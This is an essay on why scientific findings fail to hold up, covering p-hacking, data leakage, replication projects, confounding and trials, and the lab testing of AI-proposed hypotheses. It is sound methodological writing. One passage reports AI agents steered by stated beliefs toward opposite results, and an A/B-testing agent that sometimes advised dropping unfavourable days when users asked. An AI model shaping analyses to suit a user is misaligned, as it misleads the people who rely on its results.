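Physicists normally require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. Theorists still wrote hundreds of papers about the bump, partly because two experiments had seen it in nearly the same place. By August 2016 both experiments had collected several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

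### Searches that nobody counts

These corrections work only if researchers know how many tests they have run. ATLAS could calculate the range it had searched, but in many studies the search is hidden in the analyst's choices. Some analysts practise p-hacking, trying one analysis after another until the p-value is low enough. Gelman and Loken argue in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem without knowing it.

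Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect found only in men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only in women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data and runs the one analysis that seems sensible. If the data had been different, she would have run another that seemed just as sensible. Because her choice of test depended on the data, she can't rely on the false positive rate of one in 20, which assumes a test fixed in advance.

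Gelman and Loken see the same flexibility in a published study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference and found no overall link with those views, but they did find a stronger link among men of high social status. In the American sample, this result became significant only after they removed two survey questions they considered unreliable. Each choice is defensible but depended on the data.

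Outsiders usually see only the analysis that a researcher reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used AI agents to reveal the analyses that go unreported. They gave the agents the same survey data and asked them all whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They also gave them a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, but asked for rigorous analysis, not for any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

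Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The two sets of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but diverged as they decided what to try next and again when they picked a model to report. Some of the gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another AI model. For 31 of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers saw no major error.

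This experiment probably overstates what agents do by default, since every agent had to choose one of 100 models with a stated belief in mind. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which agents shifted their estimates only modestly unless the prompts explicitly pushed them to. But the experiment shows that a motivated user could easily get a respectable-looking result, because each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes such users, who asked a company's agent for reasons to remove an inconvenient date from an experiment, and reports that the agent sometimes recommended dropping unfavourable days.

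Miao and colleagues suggest that being able to run analyses easily can also help guard against false patterns. Agents can run many reasonable analyses of one dataset, so readers can see how extreme the published one is. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range.

### Data leakage and reused tests

In machine learning, researchers guard against chance patterns by training a model on some of the data and testing it on the rest. This safeguard fails if information from the test data reaches the model during training, which is called data leakage. Suppose the hospital picks the 20 proteins that differ most between patients and healthy people across all 10,000 samples, and only then sets aside 2,000 samples for testing. The test samples have already influenced the choice of proteins, so chance differences among them will make the model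 look more accurate than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only errors that somebody has found, so it doesn't show how common leakage is. In some cases, leakage accounted for a paper's main finding. In four papers on predicting civil wars, complex models appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

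Leakage in individual studies can also distort meta-analyses. One meta-analysis had concluded that brain scans predict recovery from depression better than clinical information does. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, found signs of leakage in 45% of the meta-analysis's brain-scan studies and 38% of its clinical ones. When they excluded those studies, the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a test separates two groups, fell from about 12.6 to 7.5 for scans and from 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical information. Scans still predicted recovery better, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04).

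The size of the problem seems to vary by field. For schizophrenia detection from electrical brain recordings, *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* reports a median accuracy of 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without, though the two groups may differ in other ways. By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. That rating relied on the studies' own descriptions of their methods, which may not reveal leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, could not have caught the civil-war errors by reading the papers.

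*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) added leaks to clean analyses of 2,047 datasets and measured the change in AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Two of the leaks were searches for a lucky score. Choosing between models by their test results raised AUC by an average of 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045. Rescaling the data before splitting it, a mistake that textbooks emphasise, changed AUC by only 0.005 or less.

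Reusing a test set has the same effect, even when no model is trained on it. If 200 teams enter models that guess at random in a contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will score about 54%. Correcting for this is easy if the teams fix their models in advance. But analysts usually choose each model after seeing how the last one did, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proposes that analysts use the test data only through a program. If a result from the training data holds up on the test data, the program merely confirms it. Otherwise, it gives an answer with random noise added. The analyst then learns too little about the test data to tailor a model to them.

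In at least one famous case, reuse did less damage than this reasoning suggests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test for models that label photographs, after researchers had used the old one for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues concluded that overuse was an unlikely cause, though Roth cites the drop as evidence of it. If the newest models had merely adapted to the old photographs, their accuracy should have fallen the most. Instead, the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The new photographs were probably a little harder. The size of the test may also have helped, since Roth found that the gain from picking a lucky starting point vanished in datasets of about 5,000 rows,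 though many medical datasets are much smaller.

### AutoDiscovery and the search for surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches a dataset without starting from a research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) explain in *AUTODISCOVERY* that a language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, interprets the output and proposes further hypotheses. In their experiments, the system tested 500 hypotheses for each dataset. It chooses which lines of inquiry to pursue using Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far new evidence shifts a belief.

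Before testing a hypothesis, the system asks the model 30 times whether it is true, then asks another 30 times after showing it the results. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the test and 3 times after. The calculation starts with one notional vote each for "true" and "false", so the initial belief is 25 out of 32, or 78%. Pooling all 60 answers gives 28 out of 62, or 45%. Because the belief has crossed 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise, and the system explores that line of inquiry more. A version from February 2026 lets the model choose among five grades of belief and scores the size of the shift.

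Agarwal and colleagues had three people rate each hypothesis flagged as surprising in four datasets. The raters were also surprised by about 67% of the hypotheses found through Bayesian surprise, compared with 11% of those found by a search that asked the model directly whether it was surprised. The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were recruited online and had a master's degree or doctorate in some scientific or technical field. They judged whether they believed each hypothesis and whether it was interesting or useful, but did not check whether it was true. In The AI Economy's *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*, project leader Bodhisattwa Majumder says only that a surprising result is "worth looking at" and that perhaps one or two would merit a paper.

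Surprising results are worth examining because expected ones teach little, but they are less likely to be true, since surprising hypotheses by definition have low prior probabilities. At 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, a positive result is 94% likely to be true if the hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, but only 46% likely if it had a 5% chance. Errors in the data can also produce surprising results. A mislabelled column or a freezer whose temperature drifts can create a relationship that contradicts everything known about the subject, and a search that favours surprising results will favour that relationship too.

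Agarwal and colleagues found that more of the model's beliefs shifted from "supported" to "unsupported" than the reverse. Some of those hypotheses may be true ones that a small dataset had too little power to confirm. The scoring does not guard against this directly, because it weights evidence by how many times the system queries the model, not by how many people are in the dataset. The instructions also encourage the model to invent new variables and look at subsets of the data, which gives it many more ways to find a false pattern, and the paper describes no correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

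The system's best-known result so far concerns breast cancer. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran the system on the records of about 1,100 patients in an already heavily studied public database. The first run tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each and classed 27 as positive, but the team judged none of the 27 clinically useful. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) likewise says that some hypotheses looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context.

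A cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the positive results, and the team gave the comments to the system for a second run of 500 hypotheses. This time 108 were positive, many of them already familiar to biologists. The researchers examined the 13 with the largest shifts in belief and followed up the third on the list. This hypothesis was that the genes for PD-1 and PD-L1 are more active in lobular tumours, a less common type of breast cancer, than in ductal tumours, the most common type. Some cancer drugs work by blocking these two proteins, which restrain immune cells. Doctors have usually thought that lobular tumours provoke little immune response, and several trials of such drugs have excluded patients with these tumours.

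The team checked the hypothesis in a second group of patients, with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. Both genes were slightly more active in the lobular tumours, with median readings of 5.54 against 5.48 (p = 0.034) and 5.51 against 5.45 (p = 0.032). This replicates the finding in new patients, and earlier studies had also suggested a stronger immune response in lobular tumours. But the differences are small, and neither p-value meets the 0.025 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for two tests requires. The two results are also not fully independent, since both genes tend to be active where immune cells gather.

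Ai2 (2026) announced that laboratory analysis of tumour samples had then confirmed the observation. The analysis found more immune cells carrying PD-1 in 12 lobular tumours than in six samples of healthy breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours attract immune cells, but it doesn't test the hypothesis that they differ from ductal tumours, because no ductal tumours were included. Running the same analysis on ductal tumours would test that directly.

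## What does replication show, and how many findings survive it?

Whether the lobular-tumour finding held up in the second group of patients depends on how strict the criterion is. The results of large replication projects also depend on the criterion. Since 2015, researchers in four such projects have retested several hundred findings from psychology, biomedicine and the social sciences. By the most common criterion, between 20% and 49% of the findings survived, but other criteria give much higher or lower rates from the same data.

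### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication repeats the original method as closely as possible on new data. It tests whether the first result came from chance or from a fault specific to the first study. Measuring the same two genes in a second group of patients was a direct replication. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by a different method, such as counting immune cells in lobular and ductal tumours instead of measuring gene activity.

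Success by a different method is stronger evidence for the idea, as in the case of neutral currents. Failure is harder to interpret, since the idea may be wrong or the new method may test it poorly. Researchers in a field that relies only on conceptual replications can therefore go on believing a false idea for years, if they count the successes and blame the failures on the change of method.

Even a direct replication changes something. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, imagine repeating a 2009 American study of political behaviour that showed participants material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, so the team has to decide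 what the claim means before testing it.

### How researchers judge success

Suppose a small study finds that a protein is 20% higher in patients than in healthy people, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 36%. The interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. One team repeats the study with many more people and finds a difference of 6%, with an interval of 1% to 11%. Another team, with fewer people than the original study, finds 15%, with an interval of −5% to 35%.

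| Criterion | Large replication: 6% (1% to 11%) | Small replication: 15% (−5% to 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, in the same direction | Pass | Fail |
| Original estimate inside the replication's interval | Fail | Pass |
| Replication estimate inside the original's interval | Pass | Pass |
| Significant when both studies are pooled | Pass | Pass |

The large replication shows that the difference exists but that the original study probably overstated it. The small replication's estimate is close to the original difference but too imprecise to rule out zero, so neither replication is simply a success or a failure.

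The last two criteria are lenient. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, point out that a less precise original result is harder for a replication to contradict. Pooling counts the original study as evidence for itself, even though a journal may have published it only because its result was significant.

### Psychology and the social sciences

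In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the average effect in the replications was about half as large as in the originals. The replicators judged 39% of the attempts successful, the figure The New York Times (2026) gives. Replication rates have been higher in other samples. Errington and colleagues cite a count of 307 systematic replications in psychology, 64% of which found a significant effect in the same direction as the original study.

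SCORE, the programme of checks on social and behavioural research, covered more fields. DARPA, a US defence research agency, funded it, and one DARPA official wanted to know whether AI could predict which studies to trust. That required far more replication data than anyone had. Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They tested some claims with new data and others with existing data that the original researchers had not analysed, and the success rates were similar. Counting each paper once, 49% of the results were significant again in the same direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria for a successful replication.

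Some replications may have failed because their samples were too small to detect a real effect. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but power is lower if the true effect is smaller than the original study reported. With 545 people, the median sample in the replications, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 is only about 65%. A success rate of 49% could therefore mean that about half of the original claims were true and the replications detected nearly all of them, or that about three-quarters were true and the replications missed a third of those.

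The same reasoning helps to explain why effects shrink. The median original study had 206 people, and at that size a correlation has to exceed about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any study of that size that finds a significant positive correlation overstates it by more than a third. Journals rarely publish studies without significant results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant.

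For about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction. If there were no real effect, chance would produce this only about 2.5% of the time. So in some of these pairs, the two studies probably differed in a condition that matters, or at least one was biased.

### Cancer biology, and the experiments nobody could repeat

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 influential papers. By 2020, it had completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the rest were not completed.

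No paper described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking for details. Data were publicly available for only four experiments. Some of the original researchers took great trouble to help, but for 32% of the experiments the original researchers gave no help or did not reply. The team dropped 83 experiments after these exchanges, and others because of expert review, rising costs and delays in obtaining materials. One university's legal agreement for sharing a ring of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made the DNA itself.

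Protocols often failed in the laboratory even after experts had reviewed them. Two-thirds of the 76 experiments the team started needed changes, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 41% of those cases. One experiment required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original researchers' suggestions, but never reached that level and had to stop without confirming or contradicting the original finding.

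Each experiment cost about $53,000. A replication took an average of 197 weeks from choosing the paper to having the results accepted, including 90 weeks of laboratory work. Relying on a false finding can cost far more. The ALS Therapy Development Institute, which looks for treatments for a fatal nerve disease, retested more than 100 potential drugs that had reportedly slowed the disease in mice and found that none of them worked. Eight had also failed in clinical trials, which had cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients.

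The 50 completed experiments included 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numerical results. In the replications, 43% of these effects were again statistically significant in the same direction. If the original results were accurate, about 87% should have been significant, given the replications' statistical power. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. Only 12% of effects in animals replicated, compared with 54% of effects in cells and other non-animal experiments, probably because the original animal effects were smaller. Nobody knows whether the 143 experiments that were not completed would have replicated more or less often.

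The project also shows how researchers explain away a failed replication. One replication tested whether a type of drug kills cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team could not get all of the original cell lines, so it proposed others from the same disease, and the reviewers of the plan did not object. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells were the reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive. They may have been right about the cells, but only another experiment could show that.

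Critics of the 2015 psychology project similarly argued that poor protocols had caused some of the failures. Researchers later repeated several of those studies with both the disputed protocols and improved ones that experts had reviewed in advance. The improved protocols did not raise the success rate. This result answers the objection fairly well for those studies, but not for experiments on living cells, which are probably more sensitive to small changes in conditions.

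### Three laboratories for each experiment

A project in Brazil addressed this problem by giving each experiment to three laboratories. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) selected 60 experiments that each used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. The organisers chose the first significant comparison in each paper, which was not always the main one. Some 56 laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. They planned these without knowing the original results. A committee that had not seen the outcomes rejected 53 replications, mostly for departures from the protocol or design faults, which left 90 replications of 45 experiments.

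When the organisers combined the replications of each experiment, only 20% of the experiments gave a significant result in the original direction. Low power was part of the reason, because the measurements varied more than in the original studies. In the gene-activity experiments, the typical variation was nearly four times as large. But even among the 35 experiments that still had adequate power, the success rate was 26%.

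The original results differed from the replications by more than the replications differed from one another, typically by a factor of 1.2. If differences in laboratory conditions were the whole explanation, the original laboratory should have been no more of an outlier than any other. The gap suggests that some of the original results were exaggerated, perhaps because researchers published only their most favourable ones. But the replications also disagreed with one another a good deal, and 95% departed from the agreed protocol in some way, so for many of the experiments it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth.

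The organisers completed a much larger share of their plan than the cancer project did, probably because they chose simpler experiments. They excluded any estimated to cost more than 5,000 reais (about $1,300) per replication. According to the Serrapilheira Institute's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, an early grant for the whole project was worth about $275,000.

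| Project | Findings tested | Significant, same direction | Original estimate inside the replication's interval | Significant when pooled | Typical effect, original and replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | 36% | 47% | 68% | Correlation of 0.40, then 0.20 |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 positive effects | 43% | 18% | 62% | Standardised difference of 2.96, then 0.43 |
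| Brazilian biomedicine (2026) | 45 experiments | 20% | 44%, using a wider interval | Not reported | Difference of 80%, then 8% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | 49% | 29% | 75% | Correlation of 0.25, then 0.10 |

The projects chose papers differently, so the table should not be read as a ranking of fields. The cancer project chose influential papers, the Brazilian one took a random sample of ordinary papers, and the psychology project used papers from three prominent journals. The fall in effect size is the most consistent result, and it does not depend on a cutoff for success.

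These projects mostly repeated positive results, so they also provide little evidence about real effects that researchers have missed. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic test used to decide which treatments to try in people. The project measured how often that test gives false alarms, but doctors also want to know how often a test misses a disease.

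### How genetics changed its rules

In the 1990s, reading a person's DNA was expensive, so researchers looking for the causes of depression tested a few "candidate" genes that seemed biologically plausible. The favourite was the gene for a protein that transports serotonin, a chemical messenger on which many antidepressants act. Early studies linked a short version of this gene to depression, but attempts to replicate it gave mixed results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a reason when they reported that the short version increased the risk mainly in people who had been through stressful events. By 2018, their paper had more than 8,000 citations.

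The literature linking genes to depression looked substantial. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, found that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Meta-analyses had covered 26 of them, and seven of those, including the serotonin gene, showed a significant link.

Border and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). After publishing their analysis plan, they looked for links between the 18 most studied genes and depression in data from about 620,000 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the popular variants to depression, either alone or in combination with childhood abuse, other trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

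Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression crudely, often with a short questionnaire, and so might miss a real effect. Border and colleagues therefore used several definitions of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to the severity of current symptoms, and calculated that measurement error was unlikely to explain the results. Depression runs in families partly for genetic reasons, but many variants contribute and each has a tiny effect, as Matthew Keller, the senior researcher, explains in CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?* (2019).

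The effects are so small that the early studies had almost no chance of detecting them. The strongest single variant known by 2018 raises the odds of depression by about 4%. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, even at the lenient significance threshold of 0.05. In a review of 103 studies of genes and environments, the median sample was 345. A study of that size would have about 6% power to detect this variant, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive. The same review showed false findings accumulating, with 96% of first reports of a link significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replication attempts that found nothing had larger samples than those that found a link.

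Geneticists responded by changing what they accepted as evidence. Cheaper technology let them scan the whole genome instead of guessing which genes to test, and they adopted the strict significance threshold for such scans. Research groups pooled their data to get large enough samples. In 2007 a working group convened by two American research institutes set standards for replication. Under these standards, a second study should use an independent and sufficiently large sample, and should find the same variant having a similar effect in the same direction. Journals came to expect such replication alongside the original finding.

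Findings made under these rules have mostly held. In 2019 David Howard and colleagues identified 102 variants linked to depression in data from about 800,000 people and tested them in another 1.3 million. After correction for the number of tests, 87 were significant again. But each variant by itself is of little use for predicting who will become depressed. Neighbouring fields were slower to adopt the rules, and Keller noted in 2019 that psychologists and others were still publishing small candidate-gene studies.

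### What replication cannot detect

A finding can pass all of these tests and still be misleading if a third factor produces the link between two others. This is called confounding. Like the drift in the two hospitals' freezers, it can affect a replication as much as the original study.

In 1988, William Knowler and colleagues described an example from a survey of nearly 5,000 people in an American Indian community in Arizona. Only 8% of those with a particular variant of an antibody gene had diabetes, compared with 29% of those without it. The variant seemed to protect against diabetes, but it was more common in people with some European ancestry, who had less diabetes for other reasons. When the researchers compared people with similar ancestry, the difference almost disappeared. Repeating the survey in the same community would have produced the same gap, and a larger survey would have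 measured it more precisely.

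## What does a physical experiment add to analysis?

Knowler's team could tell that ancestry explained the link between the antibody gene and diabetes because they had recorded it for each person. Researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they have thought of it and measured it well. An experiment removes that requirement because the researchers decide who or what receives the treatment.

### Why more data may not help

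Suppose that eating vegetables has no effect on lung cancer. A survey covers 10,000 heavy smokers, of whom 4% develop the disease, and 10,000 light smokers, of whom 1% do. Only 20% of the heavy smokers eat plenty of vegetables, compared with 60% of the light smokers. Of the 8,000 vegetable eaters, 140 will develop lung cancer (1.75%), compared with 360 of the other 12,000 (3%), so vegetables will seem to cut the risk by 42%.

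Comparing heavy smokers only with heavy smokers, and light smokers only with light smokers, would remove the difference if everyone reported their smoking accurately. But if a fifth of the heavy smokers say they smoke lightly, the vegetable eaters among the self-reported light smokers will still have a 36% lower risk than the rest of that group. A larger survey would not remove this false effect.

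Now suppose the researchers toss a coin to decide who eats the vegetables. Each group will contain about 5,000 heavy smokers and 5,000 light ones, even if some of them misreport how much they smoke, and about 2.5% of each group will develop lung cancer. Randomisation also tends to balance causes that nobody has thought of. The groups may still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

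The control group goes without the treatment and shows what would have happened anyway. In drug trials, the control group usually takes a placebo, and ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so that expectations affect both groups equally.

### Beta-carotene

By the 1980s, many studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate more beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, or had more of it in their blood. Researchers had plausible biological reasons to think it was protective, and several groups began large trials.

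The first big result came from Finland in 1994. Researchers had randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers to take beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or neither. Over five to eight years, 474 of the men taking beta-carotene developed lung cancer, compared with 402 of the almost equal number not taking it, an increase of 18%. In an American trial, people at high risk of lung cancer from smoking or asbestos took beta-carotene together with vitamin A. The organisers stopped the treatment 21 months early, in January 1996, when lung cancer was 28% more common in the treated group. A third trial, in about 22,000 American doctors, few of whom smoked, found neither benefit nor harm.

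The original pattern held even in the Finnish trial, where men who had more beta-carotene in their diet and blood at the start later developed less lung cancer. Those men probably differed from the others in how much they smoked or what else they ate. Repeating the observation would never have shown that the pills were harmful.

The trials tested a daily pill containing roughly ten times as much beta-carotene as a typical diet, mostly in middle-aged and older smokers, so they did not show that carrots cause cancer. An experiment shows what happens when researchers make one change in one group, and they still have to argue that the result applies elsewhere.

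### Establishing causes without an experiment

Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke, yet scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer. Sceptics had suggested that some inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, a trait that explained all the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. No one could find such a trait. The argument is much less useful when the effect is modest, because a modest confounder could explain the effect.

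In a natural experiment, circumstances divide people into groups almost as randomly as a coin toss would. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to the same streets, and neighbours often had different suppliers. One company had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. In the first weeks of the epidemic, the physician John Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among its customers and 315 per 10,000 among its rival's. The comparison is convincing because the two groups of customers seem to have differed in little except their water. It would not be convincing if, for instance, poorer households had mostly used one company.

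Mendelian randomisation, the method that cleared C-reactive protein of causing heart disease, treats inheritance as the coin toss. It rests on three assumptions:

- The genetic variant really does change the suspected cause.
- Carriers do not differ from other people in some other way that affects the disease. Knowler's antibody gene would fail here.
- The variant affects the disease only through the suspected cause. The variants in the interleukin-6 receptor gene probably fail here.

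Researchers can check the first assumption directly. They can find evidence against the other two, but they cannot prove them from the data alone.

When the assumptions hold, genetic analysis can anticipate the result of a trial. A 2006 study found that Black Americans who had inherited a disabled copy of a gene called *PCSK9* had 28% less LDL cholesterol than others and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. In 2017, a trial in 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease confirmed that a drug blocking the protein made by this gene prevents heart attacks and strokes. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced the main group of cardiovascular events by only 15% over about two years. The genetic study correctly indicated the direction of the drug's effect but could not have predicted its size, because having slightly lower cholesterol for a lifetime is different from lowering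 it sharply for two years late in life.

### From assay to patient

Before testing a medicine in patients, researchers usually start with an assay, a standard laboratory measurement of one property, and move on to more realistic and more expensive tests. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only "partially informative".

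| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Assay on purified molecules | The candidate binds or blocks its target | Whether it reaches the target inside a cell, and what happens then |
| Cells in a dish | It changes how those cells behave | Whether an organ would respond in the same way, and whether a safe dose would be enough |
| Organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate an organ | It works among several interacting types of cell | What the immune system, blood supply and rest of the body would do |
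| Animals | It works in a living body | Whether the human disease behaves like the animal one |
| Randomised trial in people | It helps the patients in the trial, on average | Rare or late harms, and the effect on other kinds of patient |

The value of passing a test depends on the test's predictive validity, or how well its result predicts the outcome that matters. Most AI proposals that laboratories have tested so far have passed only one of the first three tests.

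### Protein binders and eye cells

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models used specialist design programs that were already public to design small proteins to bind to particular targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The companies confirmed none of the 90 designs for the other target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because its molecules clumped together and the measurements were inconclusive.

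Adaptyv measured each protein in duplicate at five concentrations, without knowing which Claude model had designed it. These precautions make the count of binders fairly trustworthy, though Anthropic plans further measurements to confirm it.

The comparison with human designers is weaker. The typical hit rate of 10–15% that Anthropic gives comes from earlier projects, and Adaptyv's comparison uses its past competitions. Neither company reports testing new human designs alongside Claude's. Claude could also use up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips in a single session, which was probably more than most competitors could afford.

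A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does. Adaptyv says the designs have completed only the first step towards a medicine. The next steps are to show that a candidate stays stable, can be manufactured and has the intended effect in living cells, and eventually that it is safe and effective in the body.

Robin, a system of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, produced a candidate drug that passed a test in cells. It was looking for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed making the cells that support the retina better at swallowing debris. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that FutureHouse's scientists tested five of the system's suggestions and then ten more on a line of human retinal cells. The control cells received only the solvent used to dissolve the drugs. Ripasudil,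 which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, performed best.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, but a human scientist who analysed the same measurements found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analysis also subtracted a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues say this signal was minimal, so subtracting it probably doesn't explain the gap. Uptake rose in both analyses, but whether the effect is large depends on which analysis is used.

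Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they clear away in the eye, but the scientists used fluorescent beads because those were available. Ripasudil did better than a similar drug from the first round, but at five times the concentration. A later update, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), adds a test in retinal stem cells taken directly from human tissue, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one cell line. The 2025 paper calls ripasudil a "novel treatment", but its experiments included no animals or patients and could not show that faster uptake preserves sight.

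### Co-Scientist on leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Google's Co-Scientist uses a group of AI agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested some of the existing drugs it suggested for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in experiments repeated three times.

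Binimetinib, which is already approved for melanoma, was the most potent. It halved growth in three of four leukaemia cell lines at a concentration of about 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. That might work better, but the cell experiments cannot show whether it would.

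For another suggestion, a compound called KIRA6, the results depended on which leukaemia cell line was tested. KIRA6 halved growth in one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar and in a line of non-cancerous blood cells at 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues describe this 18-fold gap as a potential window for treatment. But halving growth in two of the other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect those lines would also have harmed the non-cancerous cells.

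Co-Scientist's best-known laboratory success concerns liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to liver failure. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that Gary Peltz, an expert at Stanford, picked two candidate drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, but neither of Peltz's did.

The original paper, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), describes the contest slightly differently. It reports that Co-Scientist named three types of protein to target, all of which help control which genes are active. The researchers then chose five drugs that act on those proteins. Four reduced scarring, but three of these act on the same protein, so this still makes two successful targets out of three. Peltz had chosen two other targets after reading the literature, and the drug for each failed.

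The result is good evidence about the drugs, but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than an expert, because the comparison covered only five targets. If two of the five were certain to work and the targets had been assigned at random, three to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz, Co-Scientist would have received both working targets 30% of the time.

Peltz's laboratory ran the tests in organoids grown from human stem cells. It gave some organoids a scarring signal and a drug, others only the signal, and others neither, then compared them. The main measurements covered at least three separate batches, with more than 30 organoids for each treatment. One of the successful drugs, the approved cancer medicine vorinostat, reduced scarring without poisoning the cells.

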